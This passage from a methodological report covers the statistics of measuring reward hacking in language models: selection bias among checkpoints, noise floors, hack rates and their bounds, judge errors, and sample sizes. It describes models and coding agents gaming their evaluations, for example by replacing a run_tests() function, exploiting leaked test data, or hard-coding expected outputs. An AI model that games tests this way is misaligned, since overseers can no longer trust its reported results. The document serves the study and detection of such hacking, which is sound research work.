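The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half of the questions used to choose it (95% interval 0.92 to 1.80). On the other half, the gain was 0.05 points (−0.22 to 0.34), so nearly all the apparent gain was luck. The 200 splits reuse the same questions and runs, so they are not independent. The intervals therefore come from averaging the splits within each run and resampling whole configurations.

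The overstatement of about 1.3 points is smaller than independent errors would produce. Each half of the grade-school mathematics test had about 660 questions, so the formula gives 2.8 points for eleven equally good checkpoints at, say, 70% accuracy. A correlation of about 0.8 between checkpoints would explain the difference, but the comparison is rough because the study averages over tests of different sizes.

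Choosing a checkpoint on separate validation questions did not clearly improve on the final checkpoint either. In 60 runs on mathematics, the checkpoint with the best accuracy on 32 validation examples scored 0.31 points below the final one on the test (interval −0.71 to 0.06). With about 300 examples, the chosen checkpoint scored 0.01 points above the final one (−0.33 to 0.35). The larger validation set thus improved the result by 0.32 points, mostly by avoiding bad choices. Chang and colleagues then trained 12 new runs on commonsense questions, having fixed the analysis beforehand. In those runs, choosing with 1,024 validation questions gained 0.09 points over the final checkpoint (−0.06 to 0.22).

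The split-half analysis reanalyzed existing runs, and its average hides differences between configurations. It also doesn't show that early checkpoints are never better. In the RL run described earlier, true reward peaked at 0.505 and then fell to zero, so stopping early would have made a large difference. Selecting a checkpoint helps most when the checkpoints differ by far more than the test's noise.

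### A hacking policy that failed to replicate

The same bias can create a false case of reward hacking. A forum post from August 2026, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, describes an attempt to produce reward-hacking models in order to study how to detect them. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, played Wordle, in which the player has six turns to guess a secret word. The target was a graded score that was higher when the model solved the game in fewer turns. The proxy gave points for letters that were in the secret word, with more points for letters in the wrong position than for those in the right one.

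Seven attempts to produce hacking with RL failed. The researcher then trained models to imitate a scripted player that pursued the proxy for a few turns before trying to solve the game. A model counted as a hacker if it scored higher than the starting model on the proxy and lower on the target.

A model called HL, whose scripted teacher pursued the proxy for four turns, passed this test with a target loss of 0.051. The post doesn't include the number of games in the test, but HL's solve rate of 0.767 is consistent with 115 solved games out of 150 and with no whole number out of 200. The researcher then found that the evaluation used one random-number generator both to pick the secret words and to sample the model's guesses, so models that took different numbers of turns were given different secret words.

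The researcher had not planned a replication, but had to train HL again because their online storage was almost full and had not saved the weights. On a corrected test with the same words for every model, the second version had a target loss of 0.002, and a third had a target gain of 0.002. The researcher withdrew HL and attributed the first result to the winner's curse. That is plausible, but both the training run and the evaluation changed between the first result and the second, so we can't tell from the post whether the first result came from a lucky test or an unusual training run.

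The next table compares HL with two later models that the researcher kept. All the changes are relative to the starting model.

| Model | Change in proxy | Target loss | Solve rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL | up | 0.051, then 0.002 and −0.002 | 0.767, then 0.780 and 0.773 | Withdrawn |
| HL3 (five turns) | up | 0.119 | 0.520 | Kept |
| HL5 (four and a half turns) | +0.137 | 0.038 | 0.645 | Kept |

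HL5 solved more games than the starting model (0.645 against 0.530) but took longer over them. Someone who saw only the solve rate would conclude that it had improved. HL5's proxy gain is convincing, since it scored higher than the starting model on 83% of 200 shared words.

HL5's target loss is less certain. HL5 did worse than the starting model on 35% of the words, better on about 36% and the same on the rest, so the loss comes from the size of the changes, not their number. The post gives no interval for the loss. If unsolved games score zero and the two models' scores are independent, the published solve rates and averages imply a standard error of at least 0.020, so the loss is at most 1.9 standard errors. Because both models were tested on the same words, the comparison may be more precise than this, but measuring by how much would require the per-word scores. The researcher reran HL5's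 training and got exactly the same losses and scores, which confirms that the software is deterministic but doesn't show how much the results would vary with a new seed.

HL3's loss is much less likely to be noise. Even if its scores had the widest possible spread between 0 and 1, a loss of 0.119 on 150 games would be 2.6 standard errors. However, HL3's solve rate didn't improve, so HL3 is not an example of hacking that someone would miss by looking only at the solve rate.

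### Searching for losses

Researchers who keep the models with the highest target scores overestimate gains, and those looking for reward hacking, who keep the models with the lowest scores, overestimate losses by the same amount. Among ten models whose true target scores are unchanged, the largest apparent loss averages 1.54 standard errors.

A pass-or-fail test has this effect even with one candidate. Suppose training left the true target score unchanged, and the researcher reports a model only if its measured score fell. The model passes half the time, and the average measured drop among passing models is 0.8 standard errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a more extreme example, in which changes are selected for gains rather than drops. If a change makes a model one standard error worse but is accepted only when it appears to help, the accepted model looks on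 average 1.53 standard errors better than it is.

Picking the model with the largest gap between proxy and target inflates both its proxy gain and its target loss. With ten equal models and independent errors of the same size, each is overstated by about 1.1 standard errors on average.

The choice of comparison model can also create an apparent loss. If a researcher plots the target score over training and reports the fall from its peak to the final checkpoint, noise tends to inflate the peak because it was chosen for being the highest score. Ten equally good checkpoints tested on 36 questions would show an average fall of 13 points if their errors were independent, and about 6 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Proxy scores usually keep rising during training, so the curves would look like a clear case of reward hacking even though true performance on the target never changed.

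### A fresh confirmation set

The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen model on questions that played no part in choosing it:

1. Before looking at any scores, divide the questions into a selection set and a confirmation set.
2. Score every checkpoint on the selection set and choose one.
3. Write down the choice, the comparison model and the metric.
4. Score only those two models on the confirmation set, and compute a paired interval for their difference.
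5. Report the confirmation result, whatever it is.

The chosen checkpoint's luck on the selection set doesn't carry over to new questions, so an ordinary interval is valid for the confirmation result. If a disappointing result leads the researcher to try another checkpoint, the confirmation set becomes a second selection set, and testing the next claim requires new questions.

When there are too few questions to set any aside, split-half selection can use all of them. However, each checkpoint is chosen using only half the questions, so the average gain may be lower than selection on the full set would achieve. The chosen checkpoint may also differ between splits, so the result describes the selection procedure rather than one model.

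### A floor for the largest difference

A permutation test can also account for the search without holding back any questions. The ordinary permutation floor applies only to one planned comparison, so after a search the floor has to come from the largest difference in each shuffle. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains why in the context of brain imaging, where researchers test thousands of locations at once. At least one false alarm occurs exactly when the largest result passes the threshold, so limiting how often the largest result passes by chance also limits the chance of any false alarm.

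For checkpoints compared with the starting model on the same questions, the steps are:

1. For each question, subtract the starting model's score from every checkpoint's score. This gives one row of differences per question.
2. Average each checkpoint's differences over the questions, and note the largest average.
3. Toss a coin for each question. On tails, reverse the signs of the whole row.
4. Recompute every checkpoint's average and record the largest.
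5. Repeat the third and fourth steps 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the floor.

Reversing the signs of whole rows preserves the similarity between checkpoints. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* describes the same method in a brain-imaging study, where the signs of all of a person's data are reversed together. The method is approximate with several checkpoints because it assumes that the rows of differences are symmetric around zero, but this assumption matters less when averaging over many questions.

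Suppose ten checkpoints and the starting model all have a true accuracy of 50%, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. On 36 questions, the one-sided floor is about 8.7 points for a single planned comparison and about 12.9 for the best of ten. On 500 questions, the floors are 2.3 and 3.5 points. A Bonferroni correction gives slightly higher floors than the maximum does, and the gap widens when the checkpoints' differences from the starting model are more strongly correlated.

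For target losses, the analyst reverses the subtraction. The Wordle post reports 16 trained models in its search for a hacker, including the two repeats of HL. If all 16 had played the same words and counted as candidates, the floor would be about 2.6 standard errors. HL5's loss would be below that floor unless using the same words made the estimate considerably more precise than the published figures imply.

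Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used the method on language models in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They compared the activity of tens of thousands of internal features between two sets of answers, then shuffled the answers 200 times and recorded the largest difference over all features each time.

The floor shows whether the best result is larger than the search alone would explain, but it doesn't correct the size of the gain. If a checkpoint gains 14 points against a floor of 12.9, its true gain is probably smaller than 14, and the researcher still needs new questions to estimate it.

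### Metrics, proxies and seeds

The candidate count includes everything the researcher tried and could have reported. Ten checkpoints scored on three metrics give 30 chances of a lucky result, although chance tends to raise related metrics together. To build a noise floor for these comparisons, the analyst divides each difference by its standard error to put the metrics on a common scale, then records the largest value over all checkpoints and metrics.

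Verma compared four ways to stabilize RL training and found that the winner could depend on the metric. COMBO had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, but GSPO reached the highest training reward over 100 steps, with COMBO fourth. Verma recommends fixing the metric and the training budget in advance, and reporting every metric for every method. Comparing methods by their highest reward over 100 steps also favours those whose reward fluctuates more.

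Trying several proxies adds candidates in the same way. A study that trains against five flawed rewards and reports only the one with the largest target loss has selected from five candidates, even if the paper mentions only one.

Selecting among seeds is different because new test questions only partly correct the bias it introduces. A lucky seed can produce a checkpoint that really is better, and a confirmation set will show this, but the checkpoint's score still overstates how well the recipe usually does. If runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, as they did in the access-control experiment, the best of five is on average 3.5 points above the recipe's mean. The remedy is to train again with new seeds and report the average of the new runs, excluding the original winner.

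## Counting hacks: rates, rare events and labelling errors

Many studies of reward hacking label each attempt as a hack or an honest attempt instead of comparing average scores. The hack rate is the share of attempts labelled as hacks. It is an average of ones and zeros, so the methods for right-or-wrong answers apply to it. However, the most worrying hacks may be very rare, and the labels can be wrong.

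### A loophole that every run found

The forum post *Steering RL Training*, which later became the conference paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, describes training the language model Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems in an environment with a deliberate loophole. The environment graded each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which the model could replace with its own version. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's version but fails the real tests.

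The researchers ran RL with three seeds in each condition, then sampled ten answers to each of 113 test problems from every trained model. Models trained with the loophole hacked in about 79% of answers, compared with about 0% for models trained without it and for the untrained model. In another 14% of answers, the models trained with the loophole replaced the function but also solved the problem, so counting attempted hacks would give 93%.

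To compare conditions, the researchers averaged the 30 answers to each problem (three seeds, ten answers each) and ran a paired t-test on the 113 problem averages. A 79-point difference can be detected with far fewer problems. Four hacks in five attempts against none in another five would give p = 0.048 by Fisher's exact test, which compares counts from two separate groups. With 113 problems, even if each counted as a single observation, the standard error would be √(0.79 × 0.21 / 113), or 3.8 points, and the difference would be more than 20 standard errors. The control adds almost nothing to this error, because a rate near zero has almost no variance.

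The t-test ignores variation between training runs. All three runs with the loophole learned to hack, but that result is compatible with a true share of runs as low as 37%. A user quoted on the project's Manifund funding page, *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, says the environment replicates. But a commenter on the forum post reported a run with almost no hacking and asked what had gone wrong.

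Run-to-run variation matters more for the post's comparison of remedies. The researchers penalized answers that a monitor flagged as hacks, or excluded them from the updates. Most of these runs ended either with no hacking or with a rate of 40 to 60%. With penalties from a 90%-accurate monitor, the hack rate averaged 15%, but only one of the three runs learned to hack. A probe, which classifies answers from the model's internal activity, was only 80% accurate, yet none of its three penalty runs learned to hack. The post concludes that the probe outperformed the more accurate monitor, but comparing one run out of three with none out of three gives p = 1, and zero out of three is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

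The post also reports that hacking emerged in four screening runs and one penalty run. If those counts cover all five monitors with three seeds each, the comparison is 4 of 15 against 1 of 15 (p = 0.33). *SimHack* (2026) has since recorded runs with the same loophole in 31 settings, and runs with a second loophole using ten seeds per model. Ten runs without hacking would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 26%.

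### The pairs that changed

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested whether a prompt can stop hacking. They asked seven AI agents to build prediction models from tables of synthetic data, and planted in each task a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up answers instead of predicting them. Each agent worked on 90 datasets twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked for valid work and warned against shortcuts. Two language-model judges labelled every run.

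In 552 of the 630 possible pairs, the judges agreed on both runs:

| | Hack with validity prompt | No hack with validity prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Hack with plain prompt** | 282 | 55 |
| **No hack with plain prompt** | 27 | 188 |

The hack rate fell from 61.1% to 56.0%, as 55 pairs changed from hack to non-hack and 27 changed the other way. The exact paired test gives p = 0.003, the probability that 82 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly. The large-sample version gives p = 0.002, from (55 − 27)/√82 = 3.1 standard errors.

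The other 470 pairs don't enter the test because a pair with the same label under both prompts isn't evidence for either direction. They do affect the estimated reduction. With ten times as many unchanged pairs, the p-value would be the same, but the reduction would be only 0.6 points. The paired test gives a clear result, while treating the two sets of runs as separate samples would give an unclear one, with a difference of 1.7 standard errors and p = 0.09.

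The coin-toss calculation treats the pairs as independent, but all seven agents worked on the same datasets, so a dataset with an unusually obvious shortcut could affect seven pairs at once. Prasad and colleagues therefore resampled whole datasets and flipped the signs of all pairs from a dataset together. Using the average of the two judges' labels, they found a reduction of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.9 to 9.5, p = 0.001). Treating the 552 pairs as independent gives an interval of 1.9 to 8.3 for the 5.1-point reduction, which is about as wide, so the shared datasets seem to have added little uncertainty.

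The choice of agents mattered more. The prompt reduced hacking by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4 and by an average of 3.2 points for the other six agents. One of those six, DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacked 8.3 points more often with the prompt. Resampling datasets gives an interval that applies only to these seven agents. If each agent counts as one observation, the average reduction has a standard error of 3.8 points and a t-interval from about −3 to 15 points. There is good evidence that the prompt reduced hacking by GPT-5.4, but not that such prompts reduce hacking by agents in general.

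### When no hacks appear

If the true hack rate is p, the probability of seeing no hacks in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero hacks in 100 attempts gives an upper bound of 3% on the hack rate, and zero in 1,000 gives 0.3%. By the same equation, an evaluation needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack, or about 3,000 attempts for a hack that occurs once in 1,000.

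RL training samples far more answers than most evaluations do. The loophole runs sampled 256 answers per step, or about 20,000 by step 80, around when hacking took over. A hack that initially occurred once in 10,000 answers would be expected to appear about twice by then, even if training had not made it more common. An evaluation of 1,000 answers before training would miss it about nine times in ten. The untrained Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers, which is consistent with one answer out of 1,130. For that count, the exact interval for the rate runs from 0.002% to 0.5%.

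In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tools, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline, and used automatic rules to flag hacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no flagged hacks, and the upper bound on each model's hack rate was 1.3%. That bound fits 275 observations per model (240 single steps and 35 chains of steps) and a two-sided interval, whose upper limit is about 3.7/n when there are no hacks. But the 240 steps came from only 40 task instances. If steps from the same instance tend to have the same outcome, the data are closer to zero hacks in 40 observations, which gives a one-sided upper bound of about 7%.

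A zero-count bound also applies only to attempts like those tested. On harder versions of the same tasks, the two models' hack rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Thaman notes that neither increase is significant on its own, although rates rose for all 13 models.

The benchmark's main comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly with RL, hacked 13.9% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on examples, 0.6%. The usual formula for the number of independent tasks each model needs, for 80% power at the 5% level, is

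n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With these rates, the normal approximation gives 56 tasks per model, or 59 if it pools the two rates under the null hypothesis. These figures are slightly optimistic, because 60 tasks would produce on average only 0.4 hacks from DeepSeek-V3, too few for the approximation to be accurate. Fisher's exact test would have about 77% power with 60 tasks per model and would need about 65 to reach 80%.

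Even if each model had only 40 independent observations, the 13.3-point difference would be 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less certain because the two models differ in their whole post-training, not just in the use of RL. Testing them on more tasks would not separate the effect of RL from the effects of the other differences.

### Estimating hacks too rare to count

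Waiting for a rare hack to appear is expensive. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried importance sampling, which draws attempts from a process that produces more hacks and then corrects for having done so. The researchers took the openings of reasoning traces from a "donor" model that they had trained to hack, and had the model under study continue from each opening. The estimated hack rate is the average over attempts of

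(1 if the attempt is a hack, 0 if not) × p(opening) / q(opening)

where p is the probability that the studied model would write the opening itself and q is the probability under the donor. If the studied model would write an opening once in a million attempts and the donor writes it once in 100, a hack that follows counts as 1/10,000 of a hack.

EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20b on examples of hacked coding problems instead of with RL. To check the estimates, they also counted hacks directly, using 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints.

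| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Directly measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The estimates for the first three checkpoints in the table were between 60 and about 100,000 times too low, and some later ones were above 100%, which is impossible. The direct measurement at checkpoint 1 is also uncertain, because it relies on two hacks in about 10,000 attempts. But its exact interval is roughly 0.002% to 0.07%, so chance in the direct count can't explain the discrepancy.

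The estimate is unbiased in theory if the donor could produce every opening the studied model could, but in practice it is too low when the donor rarely writes the openings that most often lead to hacks. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 observed hacks followed reasoning with no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". The model seemed to have hacked by accident, while the donor's openings steered it towards deliberate hacking. A few attempts with very large weights then dominated the average, which also explains why the estimate moved erratically between checkpoints.

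The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Ranking the cases by their trend over the first two or three checkpoints placed all six in which the hack rate later exceeded 10% above all ten in which it did not. A random ranking would do this once in 8,008 times. However, eight of the ten negative cases came from models that EleutherAI had never trained to hack, so the task was mostly to identify which model was learning to hack. Predicting which hacks will emerge within one RL run is harder, and only two of the negative cases resemble that problem.

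### False flags

A labeller that sometimes flags honest attempts will report hacks even when there are none. Let s be the share of real hacks it flags and f the share of honest attempts it flags. Then

flagged share = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × f

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

The formula epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests also corrects a hack rate for a judge's labelling errors. Suppose a judge flags 90% of hacks and 2% of honest attempts. If it flags 3% of 1,000 attempts, the corrected hack rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%.

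The correction is only as good as the estimate of f. If the 2% comes from an audit of 500 honest attempts, its standard error is 0.6 points. Including the uncertainty in the flagged share, the interval for the corrected rate runs from about −0.7% to 3.0%, so these data can't distinguish the rate from zero. Labelling more attempts narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in f, so even with unlimited attempts, the corrected rate would have to be at least about 1.4% to be significant. Detecting rarer hacks requires a larger audit or a better labeller.

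Thaman audited the automatic rules by hand and found that 3 of 50 flagged runs were not hacks. This 6%, which the paper calls a false-positive rate, is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of honest runs that the rules flagged. Since the rules flagged 6.5% of all runs, wrong flags make up about 0.4% of runs. If wrong flags were equally common for every model, correcting for them would lower DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate from 13.9% to about 13.5% and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.6% to about 0.2%. All three wrong flags were borderline cases of reading leaked information, which is also the only kind of hack the paper lists for DeepSeek-V3.

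The audit also found no missed hacks among 50 unflagged runs. By the zero-count rule, up to 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one. This bound is much looser than the 1.3% bound for the two Claude models, which covers only hacks that the rules can detect.

When a study compares two conditions, labelling errors that occur at the same rates in both shrink the difference by a factor of s − f but don't create one. In BAITBENCH, the error rates may differ between prompts. Among pairs that hacked under both prompts, the share in which the agent openly called its method invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5% with the validity prompt. The judges read the agents' own summaries, so a change in how agents describe their work could change the labels even if the work stays the same. The judges also saw hidden-test scores, which makes this less likely, but part of the 5-point reduction could still come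 from labelling.

The judges' labels were least reliable on a task whose data contained no pattern to learn, where one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. In the smallest version, the public test had 20 coin-flip labels, so an honest guesser would score 65% or more 13% of the time. A judge has to decide how much of a high score is luck, and Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different thresholds for noise. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 usable cases, but the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so those figures can't supply s and f for the correction.

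### Proxy gains without real gains

Some studies replace the judge with a rule based on two scores. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combine those features. The main paper measures the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones, rather than counting hacks, and interprets any positive gap as hacking.

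In the clearest case, which needs no statistical test, an agent's "compiler" stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a table and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. Small gaps are harder to interpret. If a program had a true pass rate of 90% on both sets, the gap between its measured pass rates would have a standard error of about 5 points with the average 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. The hidden tests may also be harder. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most gaps came from features that worked separately but not together.

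The count of proxy gains without real gains comes from an earlier paper that Zhao and colleagues reprint in an appendix. Agents spent 100 steps making code faster or better, keeping candidates with high public scores. On 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, which involve speeding up graphics card code, a run counted as hacking if its code ran faster than the original in isolation but failed or gave no speedup when used to train a full model. The hacking rate was 73.8%. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of optimization problems, the public score used a few test cases and the private score used the full set, and the hacking rate was 46.8%.

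Neither definition includes a margin for noise. If the agents had changed nothing and the two scores' errors were independent, the public score would rise and the private score would fall in a quarter of runs. But the agents chose among many candidates by public score, so the chosen candidate's public score would nearly always rise. Its private score would still be about equally likely to rise or fall, so noise and selection together could produce a rate close to 50%.

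The ALE-Bench rate of 46.8% is therefore about what chance could produce. With only ten tasks, its standard error could be as large as 16 points, so a substantial amount of real hacking is also possible. The Kernel-Bench rate is about 3 standard errors above 50% when each task counts as one observation, so noise of this kind is unlikely to explain all of the excess. The excess could include exploits, honest code that slowed the full model down, and code that failed when the researchers integrated it.

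Real improvements can also be miscounted as hacks. If a piece of code takes 5% of training time and becomes 1.2 times as fast, the full model trains only 0.8% faster. With a timing error of 1%, about one such improvement in five would appear to give no gain. To measure how often this happens, researchers could time the original code repeatedly in the full model and use the spread to set a margin. A run would then count as a proxy gain without a real gain only if the interval for its private gain lay entirely below the smallest improvement that matters.

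## How many questions and training runs a claim needs

The sample-size formula for hack rates compares two shares, but the same reasoning works for any average score. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time, so for 80% power the true gap must be

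gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

Squaring both sides gives gap² = 7.85 × (standard error)². To find a sample size, the researcher writes the standard error in terms of the number of runs or questions and solves for that number.

### Training runs for two recipes

With n runs of each recipe, the variance of each recipe's average is the variance between runs divided by n. The difference between two averages has twice that variance, so

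runs per recipe = 2 × 7.85 × variance between runs / gap²

Colas and colleagues did similar calculations for deep RL in 2018. Verma applies the formula to language models, using a between-seed standard deviation of 5 points. The table also includes a column for 3 points.

| True gap | Runs per recipe, SD of 5 points | Runs per recipe, SD of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 6 |
| 3 points | 44 | 16 |
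| 2 points | 99 | 36 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula treats the standard deviation as known. A t-test estimates it from the runs and needs about one more run per recipe for most of these sizes, but the difference grows quickly as studies get very small. With three runs per recipe and a standard deviation of 5 points, the detectable gap is 11 points by the formula and about 15 with a t-test.

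Verma's advice on reading results is less reliable than the formula. In a table caption in the book, Verma calls a 5-point gain "already defensible at three" seeds, but rates that case as only suggestive in the table. By the formula, three runs per recipe would detect a true 5-point gain at most 23% of the time. Verma also writes that gaps below 5 points are noise with 16 seeds. But 16 runs per recipe give a standard error of 1.8 points, so an observed gap of 3.5 points is significant. Five points is the true gap that a study of this size would usually detect, not the smallest observed gap that is significant.

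The standard deviation has to come from separate training runs of the same recipe. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run, or the sampling error of the test, because neither measures how much a new seed would change the result.

Lowering the variance is an alternative to adding runs. Verma reports that training with weights stored in a compressed 4-bit format had about a third of the standard deviation of ordinary 16-bit training, which cut the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. But the smaller study would test a slightly different claim, because a reward might affect the compressed model differently.

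### Seeds, maps and repeated evaluations in a small game

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured where the variance in an RL comparison comes from. It compared an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from step to step, with an MLP, a network with no memory. Each agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a 7-by-7 grid and saw only the cells in front of it. The game ran in XLand-MiniGrid, a software package for small simulated worlds.

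Reveron-Fonseca trained both networks with the same 30 seeds and tested each of the 60 finished agents on the same 64 maps. Every agent then played the maps three more times with its weights fixed. With this design, an analyst can separate four sources of variance:

- Seed variance comes from real differences in skill between training runs.
- Map variance comes from some maps being harder than others.
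- Seed-by-map variance arises when different runs find different maps hard.
- Evaluation noise is the variation when the same agent replays the same map.

The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of games and the MLP in 58.9%. Evaluation noise accounted for about a quarter of the variance in this gap across seeds. The next table gives the number of paired seeds needed to detect a gap with 80% power.

| Measure | 5-point gap, one evaluation | 5-point gap, three evaluations | 10-point gap, one evaluation | 10-point gap, three evaluations |
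|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 43 | 36 | 11 | 9 |
| Average success during training | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of runs that "acquired" the task | 369 | 183 | 93 | 46 |

Evaluating each run three times reduces the number of seeds needed for a 5-point gap in final success only from 43 to 36. The published variance components imply that even unlimited evaluations would still leave about 32 seeds, because the rest of the variance comes from differences between the trained agents. The extra evaluations were still worthwhile, because replaying all of a run's saved checkpoints three times took only about a minute and saved seven pairs of runs.

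In the last row, evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance, so repeated evaluations helped much more. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as acquired if an agent reached at least 75% success in two consecutive tests during training. Many LSTM runs were close to that threshold, and replaying their checkpoints changed the result for 8 of 30. Studies that classify each run as having learned to hack or not could have the same problem if many runs end near the threshold.

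Average success during training seems to need the fewest seeds, but a point on that measure isn't equivalent to a point of final success. The LSTM led by only 5.8 points in average success, compared with 25.1 in final success. By the same formula, detecting the 5.8-point lead takes six or seven seeds, and detecting the 25.1-point lead takes two.

The smallest numbers in the table are too low because they rely on the normal approximation. Reveron-Fonseca concludes that three paired seeds would be enough for a 20-point gap in final success. With the published variance, a paired t-test on three seeds would detect that gap only about 39% of the time. The t-test needs about five pairs, and a sign-flip test needs at least six.

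Some claims need more maps instead of more seeds. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that 21 seeds are enough to estimate the gap to within 5 points on the 64 test maps. Estimating it equally well for maps in general takes 178 seeds, because the choice of 64 maps alone accounts for nearly 90% of the allowed variance. Doubling the test to 128 maps would reduce this to just over 30 seeds. With 64 maps, no number of seeds would be enough to estimate the MLP's own success rate on maps in general to within 5 points, because the choice of maps alone contributes a margin of 7.4 points.

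More seeds would not have revealed the cause of the gap either. In a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca enlarged the MLP to the LSTM's size and gave it the current time step as an input. The modified MLP succeeded on 91.7% of games on new maps, compared with 95.0% for the LSTM. The LSTM's original advantage was reproducible, but most of it came from knowing how much time was left, not from remembering the map.

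### Questions for two checkpoints

For two checkpoints that answer the same questions once each, the variance of the paired differences is the share of questions that change between right and wrong, minus the squared gap. The sample size is therefore

questions = 7.85 × (share that change − gap²) / gap²

If 20% of questions change and the true gap is 5 points, this gives 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 questions.

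| True gap | 10% change | 20% change | 40% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,250 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 3,480 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 7,840 |

Kotawala tested an equivalent formula on published leaderboard results for three pairs of models whose scores differed by 6 to 10 points. For each pair, Kotawala calculated how many questions were needed, drew that many at random from the results, and ran McNemar's test. Over 1,000 repetitions per pair, the test detected the gap 80 to 83% of the time. With 20% fewer questions, power fell to between 69 and 72%. These results confirm that the normal approximation works at these sizes. The experiment doesn't test how well a researcher can guess the gap and correlation in advance, because the calculation took both from the same data.

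Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that gives about half the required number of questions. With accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028. Using a formula with only one model's variance, then multiplying by 1 minus the correlation to allow for pairing, gives 515. This is too low because the variance of a difference includes both models' variances, even when pairing removes part of it.

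Related questions create the same difficulty as the 64 maps. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, two neighbouring models on a leaderboard differed by 6.6 points. Kotawala's formula requires only 433 independent questions to detect a gap of that size. But the gap varied so much between subjects that the requirement rose to 13,621 when Kotawala treated each subject as a cluster. That figure assumes about 859 questions per subject, so reaching it would take 16 subjects. With 14, even unlimited questions would give only about 76% power for a claim about subjects in general. A claim about only these 14 subjects doesn't need the correction for clustering.

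### Dividing a budget between runs, questions and answers

A comparison of two training recipes can involve all of these sources of chance at once. Suppose each recipe has R training runs, and every run answers the same n items K times. The squared standard error of the difference is then approximately

2S/R + D/n + 2W/(R × n × K)

- S is the variance between training runs in their true average scores.
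- D is the variance between items in the true gap between the recipes.
- W is the variance between repeated answers by one model to one item.

The expression leaves out the variance that arises because the difficulty of each item changes from run to run. For the MLP in the grid game, that variance was about a seventh as large as the evaluation noise. More runs or more items would reduce it, but more answers per item would not.

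The terms to include depend on the claim. If the claim is about two finished checkpoints, R is 1 and S drops out, and if it is about one fixed set of items, D drops out.

The next table uses invented but plausible values, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs (S = 0.0009), D = 0.03 and W = 0.12. The last column is 2.80 times the standard error.

| Runs per recipe | Items | Answers per item | Detectable gap |
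|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 9.5 points |
| 3 | 200 | 2 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 400 | 1 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 200 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1 | 7.2 |

Doubling the number of runs helps about as much as using ten times as many items. With three runs per recipe, variation between runs (the S term) alone keeps the smallest detectable gap above 6.9 points, however large the test is. If the runs differed by only 1 point, adding items would be the better choice.

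Training runs usually cost far more than test answers, so the best number of answers per run also depends on their relative cost. For a fixed set of items, collecting about √(C × W/S) answers per run gives the lowest variance for a given budget, where C is the cost of a training run divided by the cost of one answer. If a run costs as much as 10,000 answers, the values above give about 1,150 answers per run. Below that number, it is better to spend money on more answers per run, until the count is high enough that another run would reduce the variance more.

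As the AIME calculations showed, when the total number of answers is fixed, adding new questions is better than answering the same ones repeatedly. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions can detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Using the same 1,980 answers on 1,980 different questions would lower the detectable gap to about 4.2 points.

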